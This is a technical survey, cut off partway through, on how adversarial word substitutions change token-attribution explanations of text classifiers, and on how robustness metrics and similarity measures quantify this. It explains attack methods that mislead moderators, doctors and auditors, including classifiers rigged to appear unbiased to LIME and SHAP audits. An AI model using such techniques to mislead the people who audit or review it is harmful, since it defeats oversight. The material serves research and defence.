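# Robustness of token-attribution explanations for text models under adversarial word edits

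## What token highlights are and how small edits can change them

A token attribution is a list of scores for how much each word, or piece of a word, in a text contributed to a text model's prediction. Software usually displays the scores as highlighting, with one colour for words that supported the prediction and another for words that counted against it. Changing a single word can greatly change the highlighting even when the prediction stays the same. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a classifier of film reviews labels the text "press the delete key" as "Negative". When "press" is replaced with "hit", the prediction is still "Negative", with nearly the same confidence, but the scores change so much that the two lists no longer correlate.

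People use token highlights to check whether a model based its prediction on sensible evidence. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The highlights fell on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The accuracy score alone would not have revealed this problem. But if a trivial rewording can move the highlights to other words, it is less clear what people can learn from them.

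### From words to a predicted class

A classifier sorts texts into a fixed set of classes. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("midlife" may become "mid" and "life"). An embedding function replaces each token with a vector, typically a few hundred numbers. If the text has $p$ tokens and each vector has $d$ numbers, the text becomes a table $X$ with $d$ rows and $p$ columns. A neural network $f$ turns $X$ into one output per class, usually a probability, and the class with the largest output is the predicted class, $l$. An explanation method takes the text, the classifier and the class $l$, and returns an attribution, which consists of $p$ numbers $a_1, \dots, a_p$, one per token.

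### Ways to score a token

Saliency uses the size of the gradient. It measures how sharply the output for class $l$ would respond if one nudged the numbers that stand for token $i$:

$$a_i = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \left| \frac{\partial f_l(X)}{\partial X_{ji}} \right|$$

The absolute value discards the sign, so saliency shows that a token matters but not whether it raises or lowers the output. Saliency can also miss an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a one-variable network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so saliency assigns $x$ a score of zero, although $x$ is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0.

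Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline $B$ to the actual input. For text the baseline can be a table of zeros. The score measures how much of the change in output between baseline and input a token accounts for:

$$a_i = \sum_{j=1}^{d} (X_{ji} - B_{ji}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_l\big(B + \alpha (X - B)\big)}{\partial X_{ji}} \, d\alpha$$

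In the flat example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives $x$ the correct score of 1. The scores always add up to $f_l(X) - f_l(B)$. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. DeepLIFT, a related method, compares each neuron's activation with its value on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network to the tokens.

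Attention weights come for free with many language models. An attention head is a component that gives each token a number $e_i$, converts these numbers into weights that sum to 1, and mixes the tokens' information in those proportions. The weight measures how large a share token $i$ has in the mixture:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{p} \exp(e_j)}$$

The predicted class does not appear in this formula. Each attention head also produces its own set of weights, so there are many to choose from. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of BERT, a widely used language model, with 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 144 candidate explanations for each text.

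Leave-one-out needs no access to the inside of the model. One deletes a word and measures how much worse the model does without it. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, take $S = -\log P(c)$, where $P(c)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class, and compute the relative change when word $i$ disappears:

$$a_i = \frac{S_{\neg i} - S}{S}$$

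The paper's formula has the subtraction the other way round, but its reported scores have this sign. A negative score means the model does better without the word. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive review, "bonehead" scores −0.82.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many copies of the text, deletes a random selection of words from each, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a simple linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words survived. Write $z$ for a thinned copy and $z'$ for the list of ones and zeros that marks its surviving words. LIME chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

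$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f_l(z) - w \cdot z'\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

while allowing at most $K$ of them to differ from zero. The factor $\pi_x$ gives more say to copies that lie close to the original text $x$, with $D$ the distance between them and $\sigma$ a setting for how fast the influence fades. The attribution is $w$, and $w_i$ measures how much the presence of word $i$ raises the output near this text. Because the deletions are random, two runs on the same text can disagree somewhat even before anyone edits it.

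Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Let $T$ be the set of all tokens and $v(S)$ the model's output when it has only the tokens in $S$. The score is the average change in output when token $i$ joins the others, over every order in which the tokens could arrive:

$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq T \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p - |S| - 1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

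A sentence of 20 tokens has more than a million subsets, so programs estimate the sum from a sample. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the version known as SHAP and proved that LIME's regression yields exact Shapley values if one drops the limit on the number of words and replaces $\pi_x$ with specific weights, which are largest for copies that keep nearly all the words or nearly none.

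These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, which are 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives the first input all the credit for the output because it alone sets the minimum. The Shapley calculation gives each input half the credit because neither could have raised the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

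### From pictures to words

Researchers first noticed how easily attributions move when they worked on images. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call an interpretation fragile if someone can produce a second image that looks the same to a person and receives the same label, yet receives a substantially different interpretation. To find such an image they solve

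$$\max_{\delta} \; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and an unchanged label}$$

Here $I(x)$ is the attribution for image $x$, $D$ measures how far two attributions differ, and $\varepsilon$ caps the change to any single pixel. Their program shifts each pixel a small step in the direction that increases $D$, trims any change larger than $\varepsilon$, and repeats this 300 times. Of the images that still have the original label, it keeps the one with the largest $D$.

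They ran the attack on 512 photographs, against plain gradients, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. In one picture of a trailer truck, they moved the highlight onto a cloud above the truck without changing the label. Integrated Gradients was the most resistant of the three methods, but the attack still changed its highlights. Random changes also had a large effect. When they shifted every pixel up or down at random by 8 brightness levels, with no search, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels stayed in the top 1,000.

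Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the network is fragile and that the explanation method works as designed. Saliency measures the network's sensitivity at one particular input. After the edit, it measures sensitivity at a different input, and both measurements may be correct.

Work on text followed from 2021. Sinha, Chen and colleagues, in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021), and the IBM group around Ivankay independently published attacks. The method used on images does not carry over directly, because an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but cannot change a word like "press" by an arbitrarily small amount. The attacker therefore cannot follow a gradient in small steps and has to try replacement words, and a ten-word sentence over a vocabulary of 30,000 words has more than $10^{44}$ variants.

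Papers in this field call an edit "imperceptible" if a person who sees only the edited text would find it natural and think it meant the same as the original. The changed word is still obvious to anyone who compares the two versions. Even this weaker standard is hard to meet. An earlier attack by Ivankay's group, which took its replacements from a set of synonyms, changed "press the delete key" to "newspaper the delete key" because it used a synonym for the wrong sense of "press".

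Sinha and colleagues give an example in which the highlights drift further from the original with every edit. Their program replaces one word at a time, turning "a sometimes tedious film" into "a occasionally exasperating flick". The predicted class is "Negative" throughout, but the final phrase is ungrammatical and the model's confidence has fallen from 0.98 to 0.57. So "the prediction stays the same" means only that the class stays the same, and the model's confidence can still change considerably.

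To preserve the meaning, they forbid changes to function words such as "the", require each replacement to have the same part of speech and a similar word vector, and reject any sentence that a sentence encoder (a model that maps texts of similar meaning to nearby vectors) places too far from the original. These filters help, but a replacement can pass them and still change the meaning. For example, replacing "tedious" with "exasperating" changes a film from boring to annoying. If a classifier treats the two words differently, some change in the highlights may be correct.

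### Who gains from a misleading highlight

An explanation attack doesn't change the model's prediction, so the attacker can gain only by influencing the person who reads the explanation. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, analyse this situation when the person sees the input, the predicted class and the explanation together. In the case relevant here, the predicted class is correct but the explanation differs from the one a knowledgeable person would give.

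Content moderation gives attackers the clearest motive to change highlights. Sinha and colleagues list fake news detection and toxic content detection among the uses at risk, and note that an attacker could draw attention away from the relevant words. Suppose a model correctly marks a post as abusive, but the highlights fall on harmless words. A moderator may well decide the model has made a mistake and let the post through. The poster would presumably rather fool the classifier, but fooling the moderator is a reasonable second choice if that fails.

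In medicine, a small edit could mislead a doctor. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, give an example in which a classifier labels a patient's description of a skin rash and joint pain as "peptic ulcers". That diagnosis is odd for those symptoms, so a doctor would want to see what led to it. In LIME's explanation of the original text, "joint" ranks third. Replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" moves "joint" down to eleventh without changing the diagnosis, so someone who looks only at the top few words would no longer see it.

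The medical case matters more because, even without an attacker, two people may describe the same complaint in different words. Ivankay and colleagues argue that a medical professional would neither understand nor trust a model that gave two very different explanations for health records that look the same. Accidental rewording will seldom distort the highlights as much as a deliberate search for the worst case, but the results of such a search still limit how far anyone should rely on them.

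Auditors are another target. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a survey, lists audits, debugging and scientific discovery as activities that manipulated explanations undermine. A developer who wants to deceive an auditor can alter the model rather than the inputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers for tables of personal data that decide purely by race or gender on real cases but appear unbiased on the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP generate. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) merged a text classifier with a second network that steers the gradients towards words like "the". At least 98% of the predictions stayed the same in the two tasks where they compared predictions before and after the merge.

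An attacker who can edit only the input has much less power. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, by Ivankay and colleagues, assumes black-box access: the attacker can submit texts and see the predictions and explanations, but not the model's weights or gradients. The attacker may replace up to a set share of the tokens, but may not insert or delete any, because that would change the text's length. Burger and colleagues nevertheless class this line of work as white-box, and so unrealistic, because methods such as Integrated Gradients need gradients. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) repeats the objection. The disagreement is over who computes the explanation. If a service shows highlights next to every prediction, an attacker can read them without access to gradients. If only the service's staff can see the highlights,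 the attacker can't check how edits change them, but some of the threat remains, because Ivankay and colleagues found that edits prepared against one model and explanation method also disturb others, though less strongly.

Burger and colleagues add their own requirement that the words ranked highest in the original explanation stay in the text. Otherwise, an attacker could replace the most important word, and the explanation would have to change because that word was gone.

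### Faithfulness, plausibility and consistency

Whether a highlight that moves is also misleading depends on what one wants from an explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two demands that earlier papers often conflated: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computed.

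They illustrate the gap with an invented system. Its heat map highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. People who use the system make better decisions because they are more easily convinced when the map looks sensible, but the map doesn't show how the model reached its answer. In their worst case, a judge receives a forecast that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. By this standard, Vadillo and colleagues measure plausibility, because they test whether the explanation matches the one a person would give. If a model relies on "Posting" and "Host", a faithful explanation of its answer will be implausible.

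An explanation attack destroys consistency, the property that similar inputs with the same prediction get similar explanations. (Lundberg and Lee use "consistency" to mean that a feature's score should not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.) The link between consistency and faithfulness rests on an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found, often unstated, in the research literature. Under this "Prediction Assumption", a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Because an explanation is meant to represent that reasoning, a method is unfaithful under this assumption if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs.

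Both Ivankay papers rely on this assumption when they conclude that explanations that shift under small edits lack faithfulness. This inference is disputable, especially because saliency may be correct at both inputs. Also, a single counterexample can show that a method is unfaithful, but no number of stable explanations can show that it is faithful. For example, a method that always highlighted the first word would pass every consistency test without explaining anything.

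Jacovi and Goldberg gave such counterexamples less weight than the papers that cite them. They presented the assumption as a description of how researchers already worked and left its merits for later discussion. They reasoned that any explanation simplifies the model, so every method must fail somewhere, and collecting more failures teaches little. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and wanted researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. They also warned that robustness is difficult to measure for text because the input is discrete. To judge whether an explanation changed too much after an edit, researchers must first decide how large a change it is to replace "hit" with "press".

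## Robustness as change in the explanation relative to the size of the edit

Attribution robustness is how little an attribution changes, in the worst case, under small edits that keep the model's prediction the same. To measure it, researchers need a distance between two attributions, a rule for which edits count as small, and a way to search for the edit that changes the attribution most. Ivankay and colleagues proposed two formulas for text: $r$ measures only how much the attribution changes, while $k$ divides that change by the size of the edit.

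### The largest change in the explanation

In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay and colleagues define the robustness of the explanation for a text $s$ as

$$r(s) = 1 - \max_{\tilde{s}} \, d\big[A(\tilde{s}), A(s)\big] \quad \text{subject to an unchanged predicted class}$$

Here $A(s)$ is the attribution for $s$, and $\tilde{s}$ is an edited version of the text. The distance $d$ comes from the Pearson correlation (PCC), a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two lists of scores rise and fall together:

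$$d = 1 - \frac{1 + \text{PCC}}{2}$$

Identical attributions have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones 0.5, and exactly opposite ones 1. An explanation that no permitted edit can change therefore has $r = 1$. The permitted edits replace up to a fixed share of the words with synonyms of the same part of speech.

Within those limits, a clumsy edit and a subtle one can have the same $r$. The group's later paper, *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, gives an example in which a news item reports that Intel will "introduce a chip that adds support" for a type of wi-fi. One attack changes this to "launch a specification that added support", and the correlation between the old and new highlights falls to 0.27. Another changes it to "insert a dies that summing support", and the correlation falls to 0.28. Both edits give an $r$ of about 0.64. The first still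 reads like a news report, although replacing the chip with a specification changes the meaning, while the second is gibberish that any reader would notice. This difference matters because an explanation that changes only when the input is gibberish is much less of a worry than one that changes under ordinary rewording.

### Dividing by the size of the edit

To fix this, Ivankay and colleagues divide by a text distance $d_s$, which measures how far the edited text is from the original:

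$$k(s) = \max_{\tilde{s} \in N(s)} \frac{d\big[A(\tilde{s}), A(s)\big]}{d_s(\tilde{s}, s)} \quad \text{subject to an unchanged predicted class}$$

The neighbourhood $N(s)$ contains the texts whose distance from $s$ is below a small limit $\varepsilon$. A high $k$ means low robustness, because a small edit can change the explanation a lot. The constant for an explanation method on a given model is the average of $k(s)$ over a dataset. *DARE* (Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard, 2023), a later paper on medical texts, uses $r(s)$ for the same constant, so a high $r$ means low robustness there but high robustness in the earlier paper.

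The formula imitates the Lipschitz constant from calculus. A function $h$ is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input:

$$\|h(x) - h(x')\| \le L \, \|x - x'\|$$

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, applied this idea to explanations. Because nobody expects very different inputs to have similar explanations, they looked for the largest ratio only within a small ball around each input. For categorical data, which can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, they proposed a weaker version that compares each example only with nearby examples in the test set. Ivankay's $k$ also uses a worst-case search, but over word replacements.

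$k$ only loosely resembles a Lipschitz constant, because its distances are computed from correlations and cosines. These distances shrink roughly with the square of the angle between two vectors. If an edit rotates the sentence vector half as far but changes the explanation by the same amount, $k$ roughly quadruples.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also warned that no single value of their ratio is ideal, and they used it only to compare explanation methods. Likewise, a $k$ of 30 means little without the values other methods get with the same distances.

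### A worked value

When "press the delete key" becomes "hit the delete key", the correlation between the two attributions is −0.05. The attribution distance is

$$d = 1 - \frac{1 + (-0.05)}{2} = 0.525$$

The similarity between the two sentences is 0.98. If the text distance is 1 minus the similarity, it equals 0.02, and

$$k = \frac{0.525}{0.02} \approx 26$$

The paper reports 30. Rounding explains the gap, since a similarity reported as 0.98 can be anything from 0.975 to 0.985, which gives a $k$ from 21 to 35.

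The paper's own formula for the text distance is different, however. It rescales the cosine in the same way as the correlation, $d_s = 1 - (\cos + 1)/2$, which halves the distance to 0.01 and would give a $k$ of about 52. No rounding of the similarity brings this down to 30. All six values of $k$ that the paper prints beside its example texts fit the plain "1 minus cosine", and none fits the halved version. Four of them are worked out here:

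| Edit | Correlation | Attribution distance | Similarity | Text distance | $k$ from these figures | $k$ reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "press" to "hit" | −0.05 | 0.525 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 26 | 30 |
| "press" to "newspaper" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Intel, "launch a specification" | 0.27 | 0.365 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 18 | 20 |
| Intel, "insert a dies" | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 4.0 | 4 |

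The two Intel edits, which could not be distinguished by $r$, differ in $k$ by a factor of about five, as intended. But nearly all of this difference comes from the text distance in the denominator, so the usefulness of $k$ depends on how well that distance measures the size of an edit.

### What the text distances miss

**Sentence encoders.** A sentence encoder turns each text into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the texts are. Ivankay and colleagues use two encoders, the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) and the newer MiniLM, whose similarity scores are closer to human ratings on a standard test.

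A high similarity score does not guarantee that an edit preserved the meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined attacks that try to change a model's prediction. One attack filtered its edits with USE but still turned "always watchable yet hardly memorable" into "always watchable yet just memorable", which reverses the criticism. To find a safer threshold, they used a BERT-based encoder and tested five values from 0.95 to 0.99, collecting ten human judgements on each of 100 edited texts per threshold. On average, the judges agreed that the meaning had survived at a threshold of 0.98. Scores from different encoders aren't interchangeable, so this threshold does not transfer directly to USE or MiniLM. Still, a similarity of 0.91 is much weaker evidence of preserved meaning than it sounds.

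**Perplexity.** The perplexity of a text is high when a language model assigns its words a low probability. Ivankay and colleagues measure the relative rise in perplexity under GPT-2:

$$d_s = \frac{PP(\tilde{s}) - PP(s)}{PP(s) + \varepsilon}$$

This detects awkward wording such as "a dies that summing", but not a fluent change of meaning, because "a bad film" is as natural as "a good film". An edit can also make a text more fluent, which makes the "distance" and therefore the ratio negative. The small constant $\varepsilon$ does not prevent this, since it only protects against dividing by a perplexity of zero.

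There is evidence that fluent replacements often change the meaning. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people original reviews and versions altered by nine attacks designed to flip a model's prediction. Three of the attacks took their replacements from a masked language model, which is trained to guess hidden words from their context. For two of those three, people gave the altered text its original label, positive or negative, only 55.4% of the time, little better than chance, compared with 88.8% for unaltered reviews. Changing the meaning is more useful for flipping a prediction than for changing an explanation, so the problem may be milder for explanation attacks, but perplexity would not detect it in either case.

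Ivankay and colleagues also use the grammar checker LanguageTool to count the grammar errors that an edit adds. They report this count next to $k$ and do not divide by it, which is sensible because many edits add no errors, and that would mean dividing by zero.

The count is a poor guide to what people notice. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that LanguageTool flagged errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, whereas readers who saw each altered text beside its original reported new errors in 40.6%. Surprisingly, readers were less suspicious of texts in which they saw grammar mistakes, judging 44.6% of them to be computer-altered, compared with 73.0% of the texts in which they saw none. Perhaps people expect film and restaurant reviews to contain mistakes. Unclear meaning predicted suspicion much better. Readers suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated least clear and 25.5% of those they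 rated clearest.

General encoders may not capture the differences that matter to a doctor. For their medical texts, Ivankay and colleagues therefore measure similarity with a model that had the best results on MedSTS, a dataset for judging how similar two medical texts are. This is a reasonable change, but the model can still give a high similarity score to texts that differ in medically important ways. In one drug review, changing "sexual" to "nerve" in "no side effects except sexual dysfunction" still gives a similarity of 0.93. A doctor would treat these as different side effects, so a change in the explanation may be appropriate.

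No single measure here is enough to show that a reader would accept the edited text as equivalent. Because the measures fail in different ways, good scores on several are stronger evidence than a good score on one. Ivankay and colleagues report the measures separately as well as within $k$, and the separate figures are often easier to interpret.

### When the text distance is close to zero

The choice of text distance can change $k$ by orders of magnitude. In the "hit" example, the attribution distance is 0.525 however the text distance is measured. If the pair's encoder similarity were 0.99 instead of 0.98, $k$ would rise from 26 to 52, and at 0.999 it would be 525. If the text distance were instead a 50% rise in perplexity, $k$ would be about 1. Values of $k$ are comparable only when they use the same text distance, and even then a few nearly identical pairs can dominate the results.

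When one averages $k$ over a dataset, the order of averaging and dividing matters. Suppose two texts both have an attribution distance of 0.5, and their text distances are 0.02 and 0.2. Their values of $k$ are 25 and 2.5, with an average of 13.75. Averaging the distances first and then dividing gives 0.5 / 0.11, or about 4.5. The definition uses the average of the ratios, but most of the constants in *DARE* match the ratio of the averages. For Integrated Gradients on abstracts about cancer, for example, the average cosine between attributions is 0.06, which gives a distance of 0.47, and the average text similarity is 0.79, which gives a distance of 0.21. Dividing these gives 2.2, the value in the paper. The ratio of the averages is less sensitive to extreme cases than the average of the ratios.

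It is also questionable whether $k$ should keep rising as edits get smaller. Once readers accept that two texts mean the same, an attacker gains nothing from making them more similar. Yet for the same change in attributions, $k$ doubles when the similarity rises from 0.98 to 0.99. For a method with some randomness, such as LIME, $k$ has no upper limit, because the attribution distance stays above zero as the text distance approaches zero.

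Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, avoid very small denominators by dividing by the distance or a small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$, whichever is larger. They work with tables of numbers rather than text, but the same approach would work for $k$. They also replace the absolute change in each score with its percentage change, so that methods with large and small scores can be compared. This creates another small denominator when a score starts close to zero, and the percentage change can then be enormous.

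Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, limit the size of the edit instead of dividing by it. They allow at most a fixed number of synonym replacements and require the model's score for the predicted class to change by no more than a threshold $\tau$. They then search for the qualifying edit that most changes the ranking of the tokens. The limit on the score is stricter than Ivankay's condition, which fixes only the class. But a fixed limit again treats all qualifying edits as equal, so it works well only if the list of synonyms is good. In practice, a measure that strictly limits edits and reports how far the highlights moved seems easier to interpret than a ratio.

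### Why an attack gives only a lower bound

To compute $k(s)$ exactly, one would have to examine every permitted edit. Ivankay and colleagues reduce the task by allowing 15 candidate words at each position and capping the share of replaced words at $\rho_{\max}$. They put the number of remaining texts at

$$|\mathbb{C}|^{\,|s| \cdot \rho_{\max}}$$

where $|\mathbb{C}|$ is the number of candidates and $|s|$ is the length of the text. For a text of 100 words and a cap of 15%, this is $15^{15}$, or about $4 \times 10^{17}$. A computer that produced a thousand explanations per second would need roughly 14 million years. Even this is an undercount, because it assumes that the attacker has already settled which 15 words to replace. If the attacker can choose the positions too, there are around $10^{35}$ texts.

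An actual attack tests far fewer. With 15 candidates at each of 100 positions, Ivankay's attack tries at most 1,500 replacements, and it keeps each improvement it finds. It also selects replacements by how far they move the attribution, regardless of the text distance, so it may not choose the edit with the highest ratio.

Whatever edit $\tilde{s}_{\text{found}}$ the attack ends up with, its ratio cannot exceed the maximum:

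$$\frac{d\big[A(\tilde{s}_{\text{found}}), A(s)\big]}{d_s(\tilde{s}_{\text{found}}, s)} \le k(s)$$

An attack therefore gives a lower bound on $k$. A high ratio shows that the explanation is fragile, at least by the chosen distances, but finding only low ratios may mean either that the explanation is robust or that the search was poor. The $r$ found by an attack is likewise always at least as high as the true one, so it can make explanations look more robust than they are.

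Comparisons between models have the same weakness. Suppose an attack finds a $k$ of 2 on one model and 5 on another. The first model may still be less robust, because a better attack might find 10 on it and still only 5 on the second. This is a particular concern when someone has trained a model to resist the same attack that is later used to test it. Ivankay and colleagues acknowledge in *DARE* that their method guarantees no minimum level of robustness, and that a model that withstands it may fail against a stronger attack. Only a certified guarantee, which is a proof that covers every permitted edit, can put an upper limit on $k$.

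### Worst case and average case

Many measures with similar names don't search for the worst edit. They make random changes and report the typical effect. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution*, a method for explaining language models that write text, comes with a measure of this kind. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds random noise to the vector of each token, recomputes the attribution several times, and takes the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each token's score. For $T$ tokens, the result is

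$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \sigma_i$$

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) instead compares the attributions for several variants of a prompt, including paraphrases, and averages how well the rankings agree. Neither method involves an adversary.

The average and maximum attribution distances can differ greatly. For example, if one of 225 possible edits exactly reverses the highlights and the others leave them unchanged, the average distance is about 0.004 and the maximum is 1. The average is a reasonable measure for a user worried about accidental rewording, but someone facing a deliberate attacker needs the maximum.

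Searching for the worst edit can itself lower the measured correlation, as a control used by Yin and colleagues shows. The control was a fake explanation method that assigns random scores to the tokens. Two random rankings have a correlation of zero on average, but after the search, the correlation for this method on film reviews was −0.34, compared with 0.85 for a method based on plain gradients. Ivankay and colleagues also ran a version of their first attack that picks both words and synonyms at random, to separate the effect of the search from the effect of replacing words.

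Max-sensitivity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, is a worst-case measure without a division. It is the largest change in the explanation within a radius $\rho_0$ of the input:

$$\text{SENS}_{\text{MAX}}(x) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le \rho_0} \|A(y) - A(x)\|$$

Max-sensitivity can never exceed the local Lipschitz constant times the radius, but the Lipschitz constant can be unbounded while max-sensitivity is finite. This happens with the network from the previous section whose output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Its gradient is 1 just below $x = 1$ and 0 just above. Two inputs 0.001 apart, one on each side, give a ratio of 1,000, and moving them closer together raises the ratio without limit, while max-sensitivity stays at 1. Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity for this reason, and they estimate it by sampling random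 points within the radius. The largest change in a sample is again only a lower bound on the true maximum.

The measure was tested on images. Applying it to text would normally mean adding noise to the vectors that represent the tokens, which is a different test from replacing words. Most points near the vector for "press" don't correspond to any word, so an attacker who can only type text could never reach them. The vector for a synonym such as "hit" may lie outside the radius used for the noise. An explanation can therefore be stable under noise but change a lot when words are replaced with synonyms, or the reverse.

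Yeh and colleagues also note that an explanation that is the same for every input gets the best possible max-sensitivity score. The formulas for $r$ and $k$ would also give it perfect scores, an $r$ of 1 and a $k$ of 0. Yeh and colleagues therefore pair max-sensitivity with a measure of fidelity, which tests how well the attribution scores predict the change in the model's output when the input changes substantially. The constant explanation generally fails that test.

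## Comparing two lists of highlighted words

Different formulas for the similarity of two attributions can give very different numbers for the same pair. In *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, Burger, Walter and Le (2024) give an example in which a patient describes heartburn and stomach pain. Replacing "lot" with "lots" and "vomit" with "puked" changes LIME's top six words from "heartburn, eat, vomit, choking, feel, lot" to "heartburn, choking, puked, eat, like, pain". On a scale from 0 to 1, the nine formulas they tried gave similarities ranging from 0.10 to 0.90.

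### Measures that compare scores

If an attack only replaces words one for one, both texts have the same number of words, $n$, and one can compare the scores position by position. The score of "press" in the original is then compared with the score of "hit" in the edited text. Write $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the scores at position $i$ before and after the edit, and $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ for their averages. The Pearson correlation, which Ivankay's group uses in $r$ and $k$, is

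$$\text{PCC} = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(b_i - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar{b})^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation stays at 1 if every score doubles or rises by the same amount. This is convenient because many explanation methods have no natural unit, but it also means the correlation can't detect highlights that all fade in proportion.

Cosine similarity is the same formula without subtracting the averages:

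$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The difference between cosine similarity and Pearson correlation matters for saliency and attention, whose scores are never negative. For the scores 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1, the cosine is 0.71, which looks like fair agreement, while the Pearson correlation is −1. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) instead rejects cosine because random vectors with many dimensions are nearly always at right angles. That objection also applies to the Pearson correlation, which is the cosine after centring. More usefully, the paper first counts how many scores change sign, and drops any explanation method if more than 15% do. A word whose score changes sign also changes colour on screen.

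The L2 distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}$, depends on the size of the scores. If the scores 3, 2, 1 become 4, 3, 2, the distance is 1.73 even though the order of the words is the same. Sinha and colleagues therefore divide LIME's scores by their L2 norm, $\|a\|$. The squared distance then equals $2 - 2\cos(a,b)$, so it contains the same information as the cosine.

They also propose the location of mass, which is the position-weighted centre of the scores:

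$$\text{LOM}(a) = \frac{\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} t \, a_t}{\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} a_t}$$

The distance between two attributions is the difference between their centres. This measure misses any change that leaves the centre in place, such as Burger and colleagues' example of 1, 0, 5, 0, 1 changing to 1.3, 1.2, 2, 1.2, 1.3, where a single strong highlight spreads over the whole text. Negative scores cause a further problem because the sum of the scores, which is the denominator of the centre, can then be close to zero. In a ten-word text with a score of 0.5 on the first word, −0.4 on the last and zero elsewhere, the centre is at position −36.

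Location of mass has a mixed record as a guide for choosing edits. Sinha and colleagues attacked Integrated Gradients on film reviews with a classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, replacing at most 10% of the words. Edits chosen by location of mass lowered the rank correlation to 0.78, only slightly below the 0.80 for random choices, while edits chosen by L2 lowered it to 0.65. On news articles with RoBERTa, another relative of BERT, location of mass did better than L2, lowering the correlation to 0.68 compared with 0.73 for L2.

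### Measures that compare ranks

Readers often care more about which words come first than about exact scores. Spearman's correlation replaces each score with its rank. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in rank at position $i$ and there are no ties,

$$\rho_S = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i \Delta_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Kendall's correlation looks at every pair of words. If $C$ pairs keep their order and $D$ pairs reverse it,

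$$\tau_K = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

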